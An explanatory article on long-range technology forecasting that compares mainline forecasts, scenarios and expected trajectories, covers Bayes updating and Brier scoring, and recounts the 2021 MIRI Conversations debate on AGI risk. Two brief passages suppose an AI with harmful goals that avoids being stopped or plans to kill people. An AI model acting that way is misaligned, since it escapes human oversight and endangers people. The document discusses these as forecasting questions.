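# Mainline Forecasts and Scenarios in the Long-Range Prediction of Transformative Technology

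## What is a mainline forecast, and how does it differ from a scenario?

Long-range technology forecasting means estimating, ten years or more ahead, which technologies will arrive, when, and what will follow. Its hardest subject is transformative technology, which would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most of the current debate is about artificial intelligence (AI), but in the 1960s forecasters were just as interested in nuclear power, weather control and drugs that would slow aging.

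In a mainline forecast, forecasters try to work out the course of events they actually expect, then consult it to answer questions about the future. A scenario is a concrete, internally consistent story of how events could unfold. Scenario writers usually produce several, and many decline to say which is most likely. Readers easily confuse mainline forecasts with scenarios because either can run to a hundred pages of dated events. They also confuse both with the expected trajectory, which is an average or midpoint and need not be a story.

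### One set of beliefs, several summaries

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 40% chance of arriving in 2030, a 35% chance of arriving in 2040 and a 25% chance of arriving in 2070. These probabilities form a distribution over futures. Now somebody asks when the forecaster expects the technology to arrive.

The most probable date, the mode, is 2030. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches one half. Here it is 2040, because the cumulative probability is 40% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. The mean weights each date by its probability, which gives 0.40 × 2030 + 0.35 × 2040 + 0.25 × 2070 = 2043.5, although none of the three paths has an arrival in 2043. The mean is also sensitive to the latest date. Moving that date from 2070 to 2170 would raise the mean by 25 years and leave the mode and median unchanged.

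The same thing happens with quantities that change over time. An expected trajectory is the central estimate (mean or median) of some quantity at each future date. Suppose the technology doubles economic output in the year it arrives, and output is otherwise flat at 1.

| Year | Chance that the technology has arrived | Mean output | Median output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2035 | 40% | 1.40 | 1 |
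| 2045 | 75% | 1.75 | 2 |
| 2075 | 100% | 2.00 | 2 |

The mean column rises in small steps through values that output never takes in any future the forecaster considers possible. The median column happens to match the 2040 path, but neither column matches the 2030 path, which the forecaster thinks most likely. A planner budgeting across many such bets may well want the mean, but it would be a mistake to read it as a description of what will happen.

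Newspapers have missed this distinction. In April 2025 a group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI overtakes human abilities around 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that press reports of a delay had compared the wrong numbers, and that the *Washington Post*, for example, had compared the group's old modal year with a new median. The lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) was 2028, not 2027, when the story was published, and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026.

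Gaps of this sort are normal for arrival dates, because a technology can't arrive before today but can arrive very late. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example from forecasting markets, whose curves for AI's arrival peaked in or at the very end of 2027 but had a median of 2031.

### The most probable path is still improbable

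"Mainline" is an informal word that people use in different ways. In the comments on the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of dialogues about AI risk, a commenter writing as Vaniver offered two readings. In the first, a forecaster keeps a few worked-out hypotheses in mind, typically two to five, and the mainline is the one with the most weight, even if that is well under half. In the second, the mainline is like a startup's business plan. The founders assign basically no probability to events following the plan exactly, but vastly more than they assign to any other plan with as many parts. Another participant had taken the word to mean something much stronger, a view confident enough to answer several very different questions about the future with over 50% on each.

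Hardly anyone could meet that last standard in a forecast spanning decades. The business-plan reading is the workable one. It defines a mainline forecast as the course of events that a forecaster thinks is more likely than any alternative described in equal detail.

"Equal detail" matters because adding detail lowers a path's probability. Suppose a path has ten steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier steps have happened. The forecaster is confident at every step, but the chance that the whole path comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that it goes wrong somewhere. It is still the best guess. A rival path that agrees for nine steps and departs at the tenth has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or under 3%, so the mainline is four times as likely. If a miss at one step leaves the other steps at 80%, the forecaster should expect about two misses in ten.

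Any detailed story about the future is improbable in advance, even the one that turns out to happen, so pointing this out is not an objection to a mainline forecast. To object fairly, a critic has to describe a different path in similar detail and argue that it is more likely, or argue that one of the forecast's steps should have a much lower probability.

A story built by choosing the most likely next step each time also tends to reach its outcome too early. Suppose a technology must pass through two stages, and each stage independently takes one year (40%), two years (30%) or five years (30%). The most likely path is one year for each stage, or two years in total. But a total of two years has only a 16% chance, while totals of three and six years have 24% each, and the median total is six. The two-year forecast is too early by most reasonable standards because a stage can exceed its most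 likely duration by much more than it can fall short of it.

### What a scenario is for

In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as attempts to set out "in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. They denied that the scenario is a predictive device. Scenarios are meant to counter the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, and to make analysts deal with details and interactions that are easy to skip in abstract discussion. Kahn and Wiener noted that analysts skip the details because no particular set usually seems especially worth treating, even though working through a few arbitrarily chosen cases would help.

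They wanted scenarios to be plausible but warned against considering only plausible ones. They argued that many real sequences of events seem believable now only because they happened, and that someone who knew no history might not believe any of them.

The encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* reports that in 1967 Erich Jantsch defined a forecast as a probabilistic statement about the future, made with relatively high confidence. A scenario need not include a probability, and practitioners in the tradition of the oil company Shell have long opposed adding one, according to Millett (2014) in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*.

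A mainline forecast differs from a scenario in what the author claims for the text. The same ten-step story is a mainline forecast if its author thinks no equally detailed story is more likely, and a scenario if the author only thinks it could happen and is worth thinking through. Some documents, such as *AI 2027*, fall between the two. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible while keeping its level of detail. He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. The team also regarded the story's year as one of the most likely, so the timing is close to a mainline forecast, though they were much less confident in the other details.

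### *The Year 2000*

Kahn and Wiener made an early attempt to use both methods at once in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. Kahn had become known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research arm, before he co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. The book is best known for its list of a hundred technical innovations, about 45% of which a later panel judged accurate (Muehlhauser 2017).

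They described the method the same year in an article for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of *Daedalus*. They listed thirteen long-running tendencies of Western society that they expected to continue, among them the accumulation of scientific knowledge, urbanization, rising affluence and a growing capability for mass destruction. They then built a "surprise-free" projection from extrapolations that fitted these tendencies. By "surprise-free" they meant that it seems less surprising than any other specific possibility, which is very nearly the definition of a mainline forecast.

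Kahn and Wiener contrasted a surprise-free projection with the economist's "naive" projection, which simply continues current tendencies. Continuing the population trends of the day gave 7.2 billion people in 2000. Their own figure, which also took into account whatever else they knew or believed about population growth, was 6.4 billion.

They then filled the projection out into a "Standard World" and set eight variations beside it. In two of these, nations were more integrated with one another, in three they were more inward-looking, and in three the world was in greater disarray, though still without a large central war. This is the scenario part of the method. Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the commission behind the special issue, wanted several futures because a preoccupation with one picture may close off paths that a society would have preferred, a reason unrelated to accuracy.

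Kahn and Wiener admitted that the Standard World had a low probability. Over a long range, they wrote, the curve of probabilities often looks very flat. No course of events seems much more likely than another, so the analyst has to make almost arbitrary choices and to some extent make the predictions up. They added that thirty-three years without many political and technological surprises would be very surprising. They had checked this against the years from 1900 to 1933, which included the First World War, the fall of five major dynasties and the Great Depression. Hardly anyone speculating in 1900 would have predicted these events.

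This is because small risks compound over time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the formula in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. If an event has probability *f* in each period, independently, the chance of at least one occurrence in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. If each year carries a 5% chance of an upheaval big enough to spoil a projection, the chance of getting through thirty-three years without one is about 18%.

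The design's weak point is that the eight variations stayed within or fairly close to the surprise-free projection. They varied the mood of the expected world more than they departed from it. The projection ruled out invasion, revolution, depression, a revival of fascism, new mass religious movements, and a Chinese economy growing at 10% a year. Kahn and Wiener acknowledged that these were the kinds of events that had dominated the century so far.

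### Revising a forecast and scoring it

Whatever its form, a forecast has to meet evidence. The standard rule for revising probabilities is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a forecaster gives a hypothesis before seeing a new piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterward. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Tetlock and his co-authors note that the prior often comes from a base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in comparable cases. The forecaster then adjusts it using any more specific information available.

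The earlier forecaster, who gives 40% to arrival in 2030 and 60% to something later, has prior odds of 2 to 3. Suppose a technical milestone has a 90% chance of being reached by 2028 if the technology is coming in 2030, and a 30% chance otherwise. If the milestone is reached, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 2 to 1, and the probability of 2030 rises to about 67%. If it is missed, the ratio is 10% to 70%, or one seventh, and the probability of 2030 drops to about 9%. The miss is stronger evidence because it is seven times as likely if the technology is coming later, whereas reaching the milestone is only three times as likely if it is coming in 2030. If both hypotheses made the milestone equally probable, neither result would change the forecast. In many disputes over long-range forecasts, people see the same result but disagree about how probable each hypothesis had made it.

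Forecasts can be scored only once their outcomes are known. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

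The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score at the US Weather Bureau because he worried that forecasters were tailoring their forecasts to the grading system instead of reporting what they thought. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that anyone who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself." A person who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty.

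Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so for yes-or-no questions it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above. Some studies still use it, so a reader comparing scores across papers has to check which version each paper uses.

Brier's own example also shows that useful forecasts must distinguish one case from another as well as be calibrated. It rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19.

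Brier's forecasters predicted rain over six-hour periods, so they could collect a long record in a few months. Someone predicting the arrival of a transformative technology may wait thirty years for a single outcome. This makes three questions much harder to answer than they are for rain: whether to reason from one expected world or many possible ones, how much to revise a forecast that rests on a strong theory when early data run against it, and how to judge the forecast before the outcome is known.

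## Should a forecaster reason from one expected world or from many possible ones?

AI safety researchers argued over this question at length in early 2022. In dialogues that MIRI hosted in late 2021, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a catastrophe, had debated several researchers who thought the odds were better. MIRI published the last dialogue at the end of February and opened a comment thread for the whole series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Much of the thread was about the word "mainline" and whether a forecaster should have one.

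Yudkowsky used "mainline" for the future that his model of the world implied, which he expected unless a miracle violated some part of that model. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and said people could hope for such a miracle.

### A complaint about sentences that are "not absurd"

Vaniver felt that Yudkowsky had a coherent picture of the world and drew on all of it when he spoke, while other participants seemed to draw on only part of theirs. They said things that were "not absurd", meaning they would pass a quick plausibility check, when Vaniver wanted to hear what they actually expected. In an exchange about politics, for example, it looked to Vaniver as if the researcher Richard Ngo was being optimistic to balance Yudkowsky's pessimism rather than reporting his own forecast.

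The two kinds of sentence call for different replies. If Ngo expects something to happen, Yudkowsky can test that against the rest of what Ngo expects. But showing that something is unlikely does not refute Ngo if he only thinks nobody can rule it out.

Vaniver connected the problem to the habit, taught in philosophy, of checking each statement against every view under discussion, including views that nobody present holds. The habit helps people notice when they have dismissed a view too early, but it also means that when Alice and Bob talk, Alice keeps stopping to ask what an absent Carol would say.

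Ngo wasn't persuaded. He replied in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread that other people look like this both when they know less about a subject than you do and when you are overconfident about it, so you can't tell from the impression which is true. He added that the roles seemed to reverse when Yudkowsky and another participant, Paul Christiano, tried to forecast the next decade of AI progress. Vaniver agreed that Christiano had been more willing than Yudkowsky to be specific in that exchange.

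Yudkowsky had a less charitable explanation. In his conversation with the researcher Rohin Shah, he argued that optimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI) survives because optimists never make their plans concrete. Take an AGI that "just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, an optimist might picture it handing over recipes for molecular machinery, and answer that it is powerful enough to change the world's situation. When asked how safe it is, the optimist might picture it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof, and answer that it is very safe. Each answer is reasonable for the system pictured, but these are different systems, and the optimist would have to choose between them to write the plan down.

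Shah said he had the same experience in the other direction. He rarely heard a concrete account of how anyone would build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and why it would be hostile enough to cause extinction. He thought the simple concrete stories about the future were wrong and the complicated ones didn't sound plausible, whether they ended in disaster or safety.

When Yudkowsky pressed him, Shah gave examples. In one, an AI assistant examines another AI's neural network and labels its parts in terms people can understand. Yudkowsky thought this might give people stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, but no way to fix the problem. Shah agreed that it was useful to specify which kind of help they were discussing. They still disagreed after doing so, so vagueness can't have been the main reason for their disagreement.

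### Many worlds, each of them improbable

Christiano thought "mainline" was a good way to describe beliefs about the future only in unusual cases. He said he held a broad distribution over futures and answered questions with probabilities. He thought this let him answer more questions than Yudkowsky, who sometimes answered only that the future is hard to predict. He also distrusted neat stories that fit everything, because they usually fail unless written in hindsight, and often even then.

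He compared his method to drawing random samples. In effect, he imagines one future after another and judges an event's probability by how often it occurs in them. If he notices that an imagined future contradicts itself, he goes back and draws a new set.

Sampling protects a forecaster from getting attached to one story, but it often misses rare events. Someone who imagines twenty independent futures has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing an event that has a 1% probability. The samples also come from the forecaster's imagination, which can make vivid events seem more likely than they are.

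Christiano offered an explanation for why asking people to "just talk about your mainline" tends not to settle anything. Yudkowsky believes that certain strong regularities should hold in every realistic future. When someone describes a hopeful future in detail, he looks for a feature that breaks one of these regularities and objects that the feature is improbable. The other person hears an objection to a detail and correctly answers that every detailed future is improbable.

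Suppose the regularity is that companies never voluntarily give up a commercial lead, and the hopeful story has a company called Acme pausing its research in 2031. The storyteller could change the name and the date without weakening the story, but every version needs some company to pause. The two sides therefore disagree about whether any company would pause, not about the name or the date.

Vaniver suggested that Yudkowsky might get something worth calling a mainline by leaving out most variables. It is easy to predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, and much harder to predict their price. A forecaster who sticks to relationships like the first can be confident about them while predicting almost nothing else about the future. That would explain why someone with a strong view of how things end might be reluctant to say what will happen next year.

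Shah objected on probabilistic grounds. When he says that maybe X will happen, he means that his distribution gives X a real probability, and he doesn't then round a 5% possibility down to zero. An ideal Bayesian reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and updates all of them, so "talk about the mainline" sounded to him like keeping one hypothesis and discarding the others. He accepted that some questions have a mainline answer. If it rains, the sidewalk will be wet, and the exceptions hardly matter. But he didn't see why anyone should always expect one, especially about something as uncertain as the future.

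He also expected the reply that no human brain can hold a huge number of worlds and add up their probabilities. He agreed that he has to approximate, but thought that dropping every world except one was a worse approximation than his own. He tries to tie his probabilities to specific worlds he finds plausible, works out some of them in more detail to see which developments go together, and checks his numbers for contradictions.

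### Updating over several concrete worlds

In practice the two sides were closer than this suggests, because Vaniver's mainline is only the leading entry on a short list. Vaniver described revising that list by something like particle filtering, a statistical method for tracking moving objects such as robots. The program keeps many guesses of the robot's position. After each sensor reading, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the reading well and drops the worst ones.

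A forecaster can do the same by hand with a few futures. Suppose progress on some technology stalls in world A, continues at today's pace in world B and speeds up in world C. The forecaster gives these worlds weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then a large new investment is announced, which had a 10% chance in world A and a 40% chance in each of the others. The forecaster applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each world's weight by the chance of the investment in that world, then dividing each result by the sum of the three products.

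| World | Old weight | Chance of the evidence | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stalls) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B (continues) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| C (speeds up) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.25 | 1.00 |

B has replaced A as the most probable scenario, so it is now the mainline in Vaniver's sense. The ratio of B's probability to C's is still 3 to 2, because the evidence was equally likely in both.

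A forecaster who had kept only world A could not have made this update. With a single hypothesis, the prior is 1, and Bayes' rule returns a posterior of 1 however surprising the evidence is. This is the arithmetic behind Shah's objection, which is decisive against anyone who really keeps only one world.

A forecaster who keeps the list of worlds but answers questions only from the most likely one has a milder problem. If the chance that the technology arrives by 2040 is 10% in world A, 50% in world B and 90% in world C, the average weighted by each world's probability is 38% before the investment and about 55% after it. A forecaster who reports only the mainline's answer would say 10% before and 50% after. That forecast rises by 40 points instead of 17 on the same evidence, and the initial 10% was a poor summary of what the forecaster believed.

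This method has a weakness too, because the real future may not be on the list. A forecaster can't tell this from the new weights, which depend only on how the listed worlds compare with one another. If the evidence had been a hundred times less likely in every world (0.1%, 0.4% and 0.4%), the last column would be the same, but the total of the product column would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.0025. A forecaster therefore has to check that total as well. A low total doesn't prove that a world is missing, since any event described in enough detail is improbable, but it is a reason to look for a world in which the evidence would have been more likely.

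Nobody can fill in these worlds completely. Vaniver usually works with partial ones, in which some features are definite and the rest are vague. Vaniver compared this to following a dozen lines of attack in the board game Go, each with two to four moves clearly worked out and the later ones only implied. Every feature the forecaster specifies multiplies the number of worlds. Three features with three possible values each give 27 combinations, and six such features give 729.

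Vaniver prefers to specify the features on which the worlds differ sharply, because evidence about those features changes the weights most. When somebody asks about a feature left vague, the forecaster may have to answer that the future is hard to predict, which is the answer Christiano had complained of hearing from Yudkowsky.

Vaniver defined the mainline as the world with the most weight. Shah said that, by that definition, he had described his own mainline at some points in the conversation with Yudkowsky and one of his ten or so leading worlds at others. Vaniver claimed that it was worth having a mainline about AI, but did not claim that a forecaster should always have one.

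Another participant thought that someone split evenly between two futures should keep two mainlines, but described situations in which even that would be a mistake. A person who is learning quickly may change their views from day to day, and might gain little by writing down today's. Someone who sees ten futures, each with about a 10% chance, would have to pick one more or less arbitrarily.

### What one worked example can show

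Nate Soares of MIRI gave the best defense of the mainline in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread, and it holds even if the mainline is improbable. He argued that people run into trouble when they describe futures by their features. Thinking about "even numbers" and "odd numbers" takes less effort than listing all the numbers, but it also lets someone claim to be imagining a number that is both. He recommended regularly producing at least one concrete example that has all the claimed features at once, since separate examples, such as 14 for even and 7 for odd, don't help. He asked Shah to describe a hopeful future in this way.

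John Wentworth, another commenter, described how modelers use the same technique. Someone building a mathematical model writes down conditions that the system should satisfy, such as conservation of energy or an efficient market, and hopes to prove things from them. It helps to look early for a single example that meets all the conditions, because finding one shows that they are consistent. The modeler can also check which of the example's properties the conditions fix and which could be different. A third commenter recalled that the physicist Richard Feynman listened to mathematicians this way. As they stated a theorem's conditions, he built up an imaginary ball that met each one, and when they reached the conclusion, he checked whether it was true of the ball.

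For forecasts, the conditions become tendencies, things that usually happen. Wentworth suggested looking for one future that broadly fits all the tendencies a forecaster believes in. Finding one shows that the tendencies can coexist. The search can also show that together they imply a result that looks unrealistic, which he expected to be how forecasters would most often discover a mistake. He said that the example need not be probable and that the tendencies need not all hold at once.

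Shah agreed that this was very useful but would not have called it mainline prediction, because a forecaster could do it with any number of examples. Wentworth answered that keeping a mainline is one way to apply the technique, and that the technique's usefulness is the main reason to keep one.

Shah is partly right about the name. The need to check for consistency is a good reason to work out at least one future in full, but not to choose the most likely one, stop after one, or assign a higher probability to a future that passes. Failing to find a consistent future is also weaker evidence than finding one, since the forecaster may not have searched well.

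### Does combining good features breed optimism?

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim than Soares or Wentworth. He told Shah that any consistent, reasonable story about underlying mechanisms will give a less optimistic forecast than "freely combining surface desiderata". By this he meant listing the properties one would like and assuming they can all occur together. Vaniver thought "less optimistic" should strictly be "no more optimistic" but otherwise defended the principle. He and Shah tested it on simple arithmetic.

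A whole number picked at random has a 50% chance of being even and a 50% chance of being odd. A person who treats these features as independent and multiplies their probabilities gets a 25% chance that the number is both, when the real chance is zero. The error grows as the person checks more numbers. For ten numbers, the same method gives a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) that at least one is both even and odd.

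Shah replied with an example where the error goes in the opposite direction. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4. Every number divisible by 4 is even, so 25% of numbers are both, but multiplying the two proportions gives 12.5%.

The exact rule is that the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B *given* A. Multiplying the two separate probabilities is right only if A makes no difference to B. If all we know is the separate probabilities, the joint probability can lie anywhere between these bounds:

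max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

For "even" and "odd", the probability that both hold could range from 0 to 50%, and the true value is 0. For "even" and "divisible by 4", it could range from 0 to 25%, and the true value is 25%. In both cases, multiplying the two separate probabilities gives the midpoint of the range.

These limits don't explain why multiplying would lead to optimism, although Vaniver thought they did. His argument was that the joint probability can fall below both of the separate ones but can't rise above the larger (the ceiling is actually the smaller). But the product is also below that ceiling, unless one of the features is certain or impossible, so multiplying can also give too low a figure. With long lists of uncertain features, the product can be too low by far more than it can be too high. Five features at 50% each have a product of about 3%,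 while their joint probability could be anything from 0 to 50%.

Vaniver's better argument was about how people search for solutions to a problem. They consider many and pick the ones that look best. If they judge each feature of a solution separately, the ones that look best will often have features that conflict in a way nobody has noticed. Shah accepted that a search treating features as independent would find solutions that don't exist.

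Shah denied that he reasons in this way. He said he estimates how likely it is that the world has a certain feature, then asks which plans would work if it does. Suppose ten plans all depend on the same feature, which has a 10% chance of being real. Someone who gave each plan an independent 10% chance of working would put the chance that at least one works at about 65%, but the true figure can't be above 10%. Shah said he doesn't make this mistake.

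Each of them brought a case from technology. Vaniver's was cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. On Vaniver's reading of a recent analysis, larger bioreactors do better on some criteria and smaller ones on others. Projections for the industry had all the criteria improving together because each could improve by itself, but that would require bioreactors that were both much bigger and much smaller. Engineers can sometimes avoid such a conflict if one criterion depends on surface area and the other on volume, for example by using a porous mineral such as a zeolite, which packs a huge surface area into a tiny volume. But Vaniver thought that both sets of criteria for bioreactors depended on volume. Shah conceded that his method would be too optimistic here if he didn't know about the conflict.

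Shah's example was OpenAI Five, an AI system trained to play the team video game Dota 2. People had listed abilities such a system would need, such as planning at several levels, coordinating with teammates, coping with hidden information, understanding cause and effect, and choosing among a vast number of moves. An algorithm that could do all of this seemed very unlikely. As Shah understood it, even OpenAI had expected to need a special method for multi-level planning. But a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm was enough to produce all of these abilities together, with extra rewards for intermediate progress and random variation in the training conditions.

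Multiplying the probabilities of separate features tends to overestimate the chance of getting them all when they compete for something limited, and to underestimate it when they share a cause. The bioreactor criteria compete over a single volume, while a single training process could produce all of the Dota abilities. A plan for making AI safe could involve both competition and a shared cause. Each side picked the example that suited it, and two examples can't show which pattern is more common.

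The principle also applies to disasters. A scenario in which AI causes extinction requires several things to be true together, for instance that a system is very capable, has harmful goals and avoids being stopped in time. Multiplying their separate probabilities understates the danger if they have a common cause and overstates it if they conflict. Yudkowsky believes they have a common cause, but that is a claim about how AI works, which the arithmetic can't establish.

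Shah thought the abstract principle was true but largely uninformative. Someone who freely combined the most optimistic features would get roughly a 0% chance of catastrophe. His own estimate was far higher, so he could accept that the true chance is above 0% without accepting that catastrophe is nearly certain.

Vaniver answered that leaving even one feature unspecified could let someone believe in a 5% chance of doom when the real chance is 100%. Vaniver had made a similar mistake before, refusing to believe Arrow's theorem, which proves that no system for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. Vaniver accepted the theorem only after having to write out an entire voting rule and finding that it couldn't be done.

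Shah replied that a vaguer model produces errors in a predictable direction only if the person using it is already biased in that direction. He knew Yudkowsky thought he had such a bias, but disagreed. Vaniver added that Yudkowsky suspects nearly everyone of this bias by default.

### Sentences from history books

Yudkowsky's exchange with Ngo about politics had touched on this suspicion. He contrasted "sentences found in political history books" with the sentences people produce when they imagine politics handling some future problem well. He seems to mean that the historical record is full of delay, confusion and half-measures, and that hopeful forecasts don't resemble it. Vaniver considered this a basic lesson and was sorry the conversation had moved on.

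In the comments, Ngo pointed out that history books written in the style Yudkowsky had in mind would also leave out sentences like "and then we survived the cold war". Real history includes disasters that people avoided. He had already told Yudkowsky that if someone in the 1930s had described to him how the next eighty years with nuclear weapons would go, he would have called the account "insanely optimistic".

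Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well compared with the history before 1946, and that countries had stopped fighting the largest wars they could. But he denied being pessimistic about everything, and said he worries less than most people about global warming. He thought nuclear weapons were a more hopeful case than AI because nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war.

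Vaniver guessed that a Yudkowsky living in the 1930s might have given nuclear weapons a 3% to 30% chance of turning out all right, and that the present-day Yudkowsky seemed to give AGI a 0.03% to 3% chance. Vaniver wanted to know whether Yudkowsky would find a good outcome with AGI ten times or a thousand times as surprising as one with nuclear weapons.

Ngo's example shows that a forecast can sound naive and still come true, so its style is a poor test of its accuracy. But one success doesn't show that such forecasts usually come true, and if there had been an all-out nuclear war, there might be no historians to record the failure. Yudkowsky treated the two cases differently because of incentives. People can check that reason against what governments and companies stand to gain, which they can't do with an impression of how history books sound.

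## How is an expected trajectory calculated, and how fast does its error grow?

A forecaster can produce a central estimate without imagining a particular future. Forecasters usually take a quantity with years of measurements, such as the price of solar panels, and assume it will keep changing at its past rate. Researchers can test this method on old data to see how large its errors would have been, which is hard to do with scenarios.

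### Trends over time and trends over output

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. That pattern is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters take logarithms before they fit a trend. Suppose a device cost $100 ten years ago and costs $37 now. The natural logarithm of its price has fallen by about 1, or 0.10 a year. If the logarithm falls by the same amount over the next ten years, the device will cost about $14.

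Researchers call this a generalized Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The main alternative is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes it as a power law:

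cost = c × (cumulative output)^−*b*

With *b* = 0.32, each doubling of output cuts cost by 20%. If output doubles every three years, cost falls 20% every three years. This is the kind of steady trend over time that Moore's law assumes, so the two laws give the same forecast. They differ once output growth changes. If the next doubling takes six years, cost falls about half as fast under Wright's law, while the Moore's law forecast stays the same. But using Wright's law requires forecasting output too.

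In 2013 Nagy and colleagues tested several such formulas on historical data. According to their results, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was "not far behind". Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), call this roughly a tie. The square root of the error, with the error measured on a log scale, grew linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% a year.

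*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

### Inside views, outside views and the choice of class

If a new technology has no record long enough to fit a trend to, the forecaster can take a base rate from a reference class of similar past cases, which psychologists call the outside view. Taking the inside view means starting with the details of the case, such as what engineers are working on and which obstacles remain.

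The argument for the outside view is that people who know a project well tend to be too sure of their view of it. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, because the true value falls outside their stated range too often. Farmer and Lafond add that experts share information, follow one another and may have a stake in the answer. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

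The argument against using a base rate is that the forecaster has to choose a reference class, and that choice can determine the forecast. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and found statistically significant improvement in 53, a base rate of 80%. Suppose a forecaster uses the other records to predict whether solar modules will get cheaper. A solar module is both an energy source and a semiconductor device, so either class is defensible. Only three of the other nine energy records showed significant improvement, but all four computer and electronics records did.

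The speed of improvement depends even more on the class. After ten years, the price would be 61% of its starting value at the rate for geothermal electricity and below 1% at the rate for transistors. At solar modules' actual long-run rate, it would be 37%.

To choose between these classes, a forecaster needs some inside knowledge of what drives the cost of a solar module. Inside knowledge can also give a reason to expect a trend to change. But such reasons are easy to find for almost any trend, so a forecaster who departs from the base rate should be able to say what would show that the reason was wrong. Farmer and Lafond, whose method uses no technology-specific explanations, recommend using expert opinion and statistical forecasts side by side.

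### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who uses *m* years of past changes to predict cost *T* years ahead will make two errors.

The future shocks are unknown. If they are independent and each has standard deviation *K*, their sum has variance *K*²*T*. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift by averaging *m* past changes, which gives an estimate with variance *K*²/*m*. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after *T* years it contributes *K*²*T*²/*m*. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

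variance of the log error = *K*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

Farmer and Lafond estimated *K* = 0.15 for solar modules. With that value and ten years of data, the variance ten years ahead is 0.0225 × (10 + 10) = 0.45. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.67, and since e^0.67 is about 2, a typical error is a factor of 2 in either direction. At twenty years the factor is 3.2. A 95% range extends nearly two standard deviations each way, which at twenty years is a factor of almost 10 in either direction.

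| Years ahead | 10 years of data | 33 years of data | 10 years of data, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

When the forecast horizon is longer than the data record, most of the variance comes from the estimate of the drift. A longer record therefore improves a forecast of next year's price only slightly, but greatly improves a forecast of the price in twenty years.

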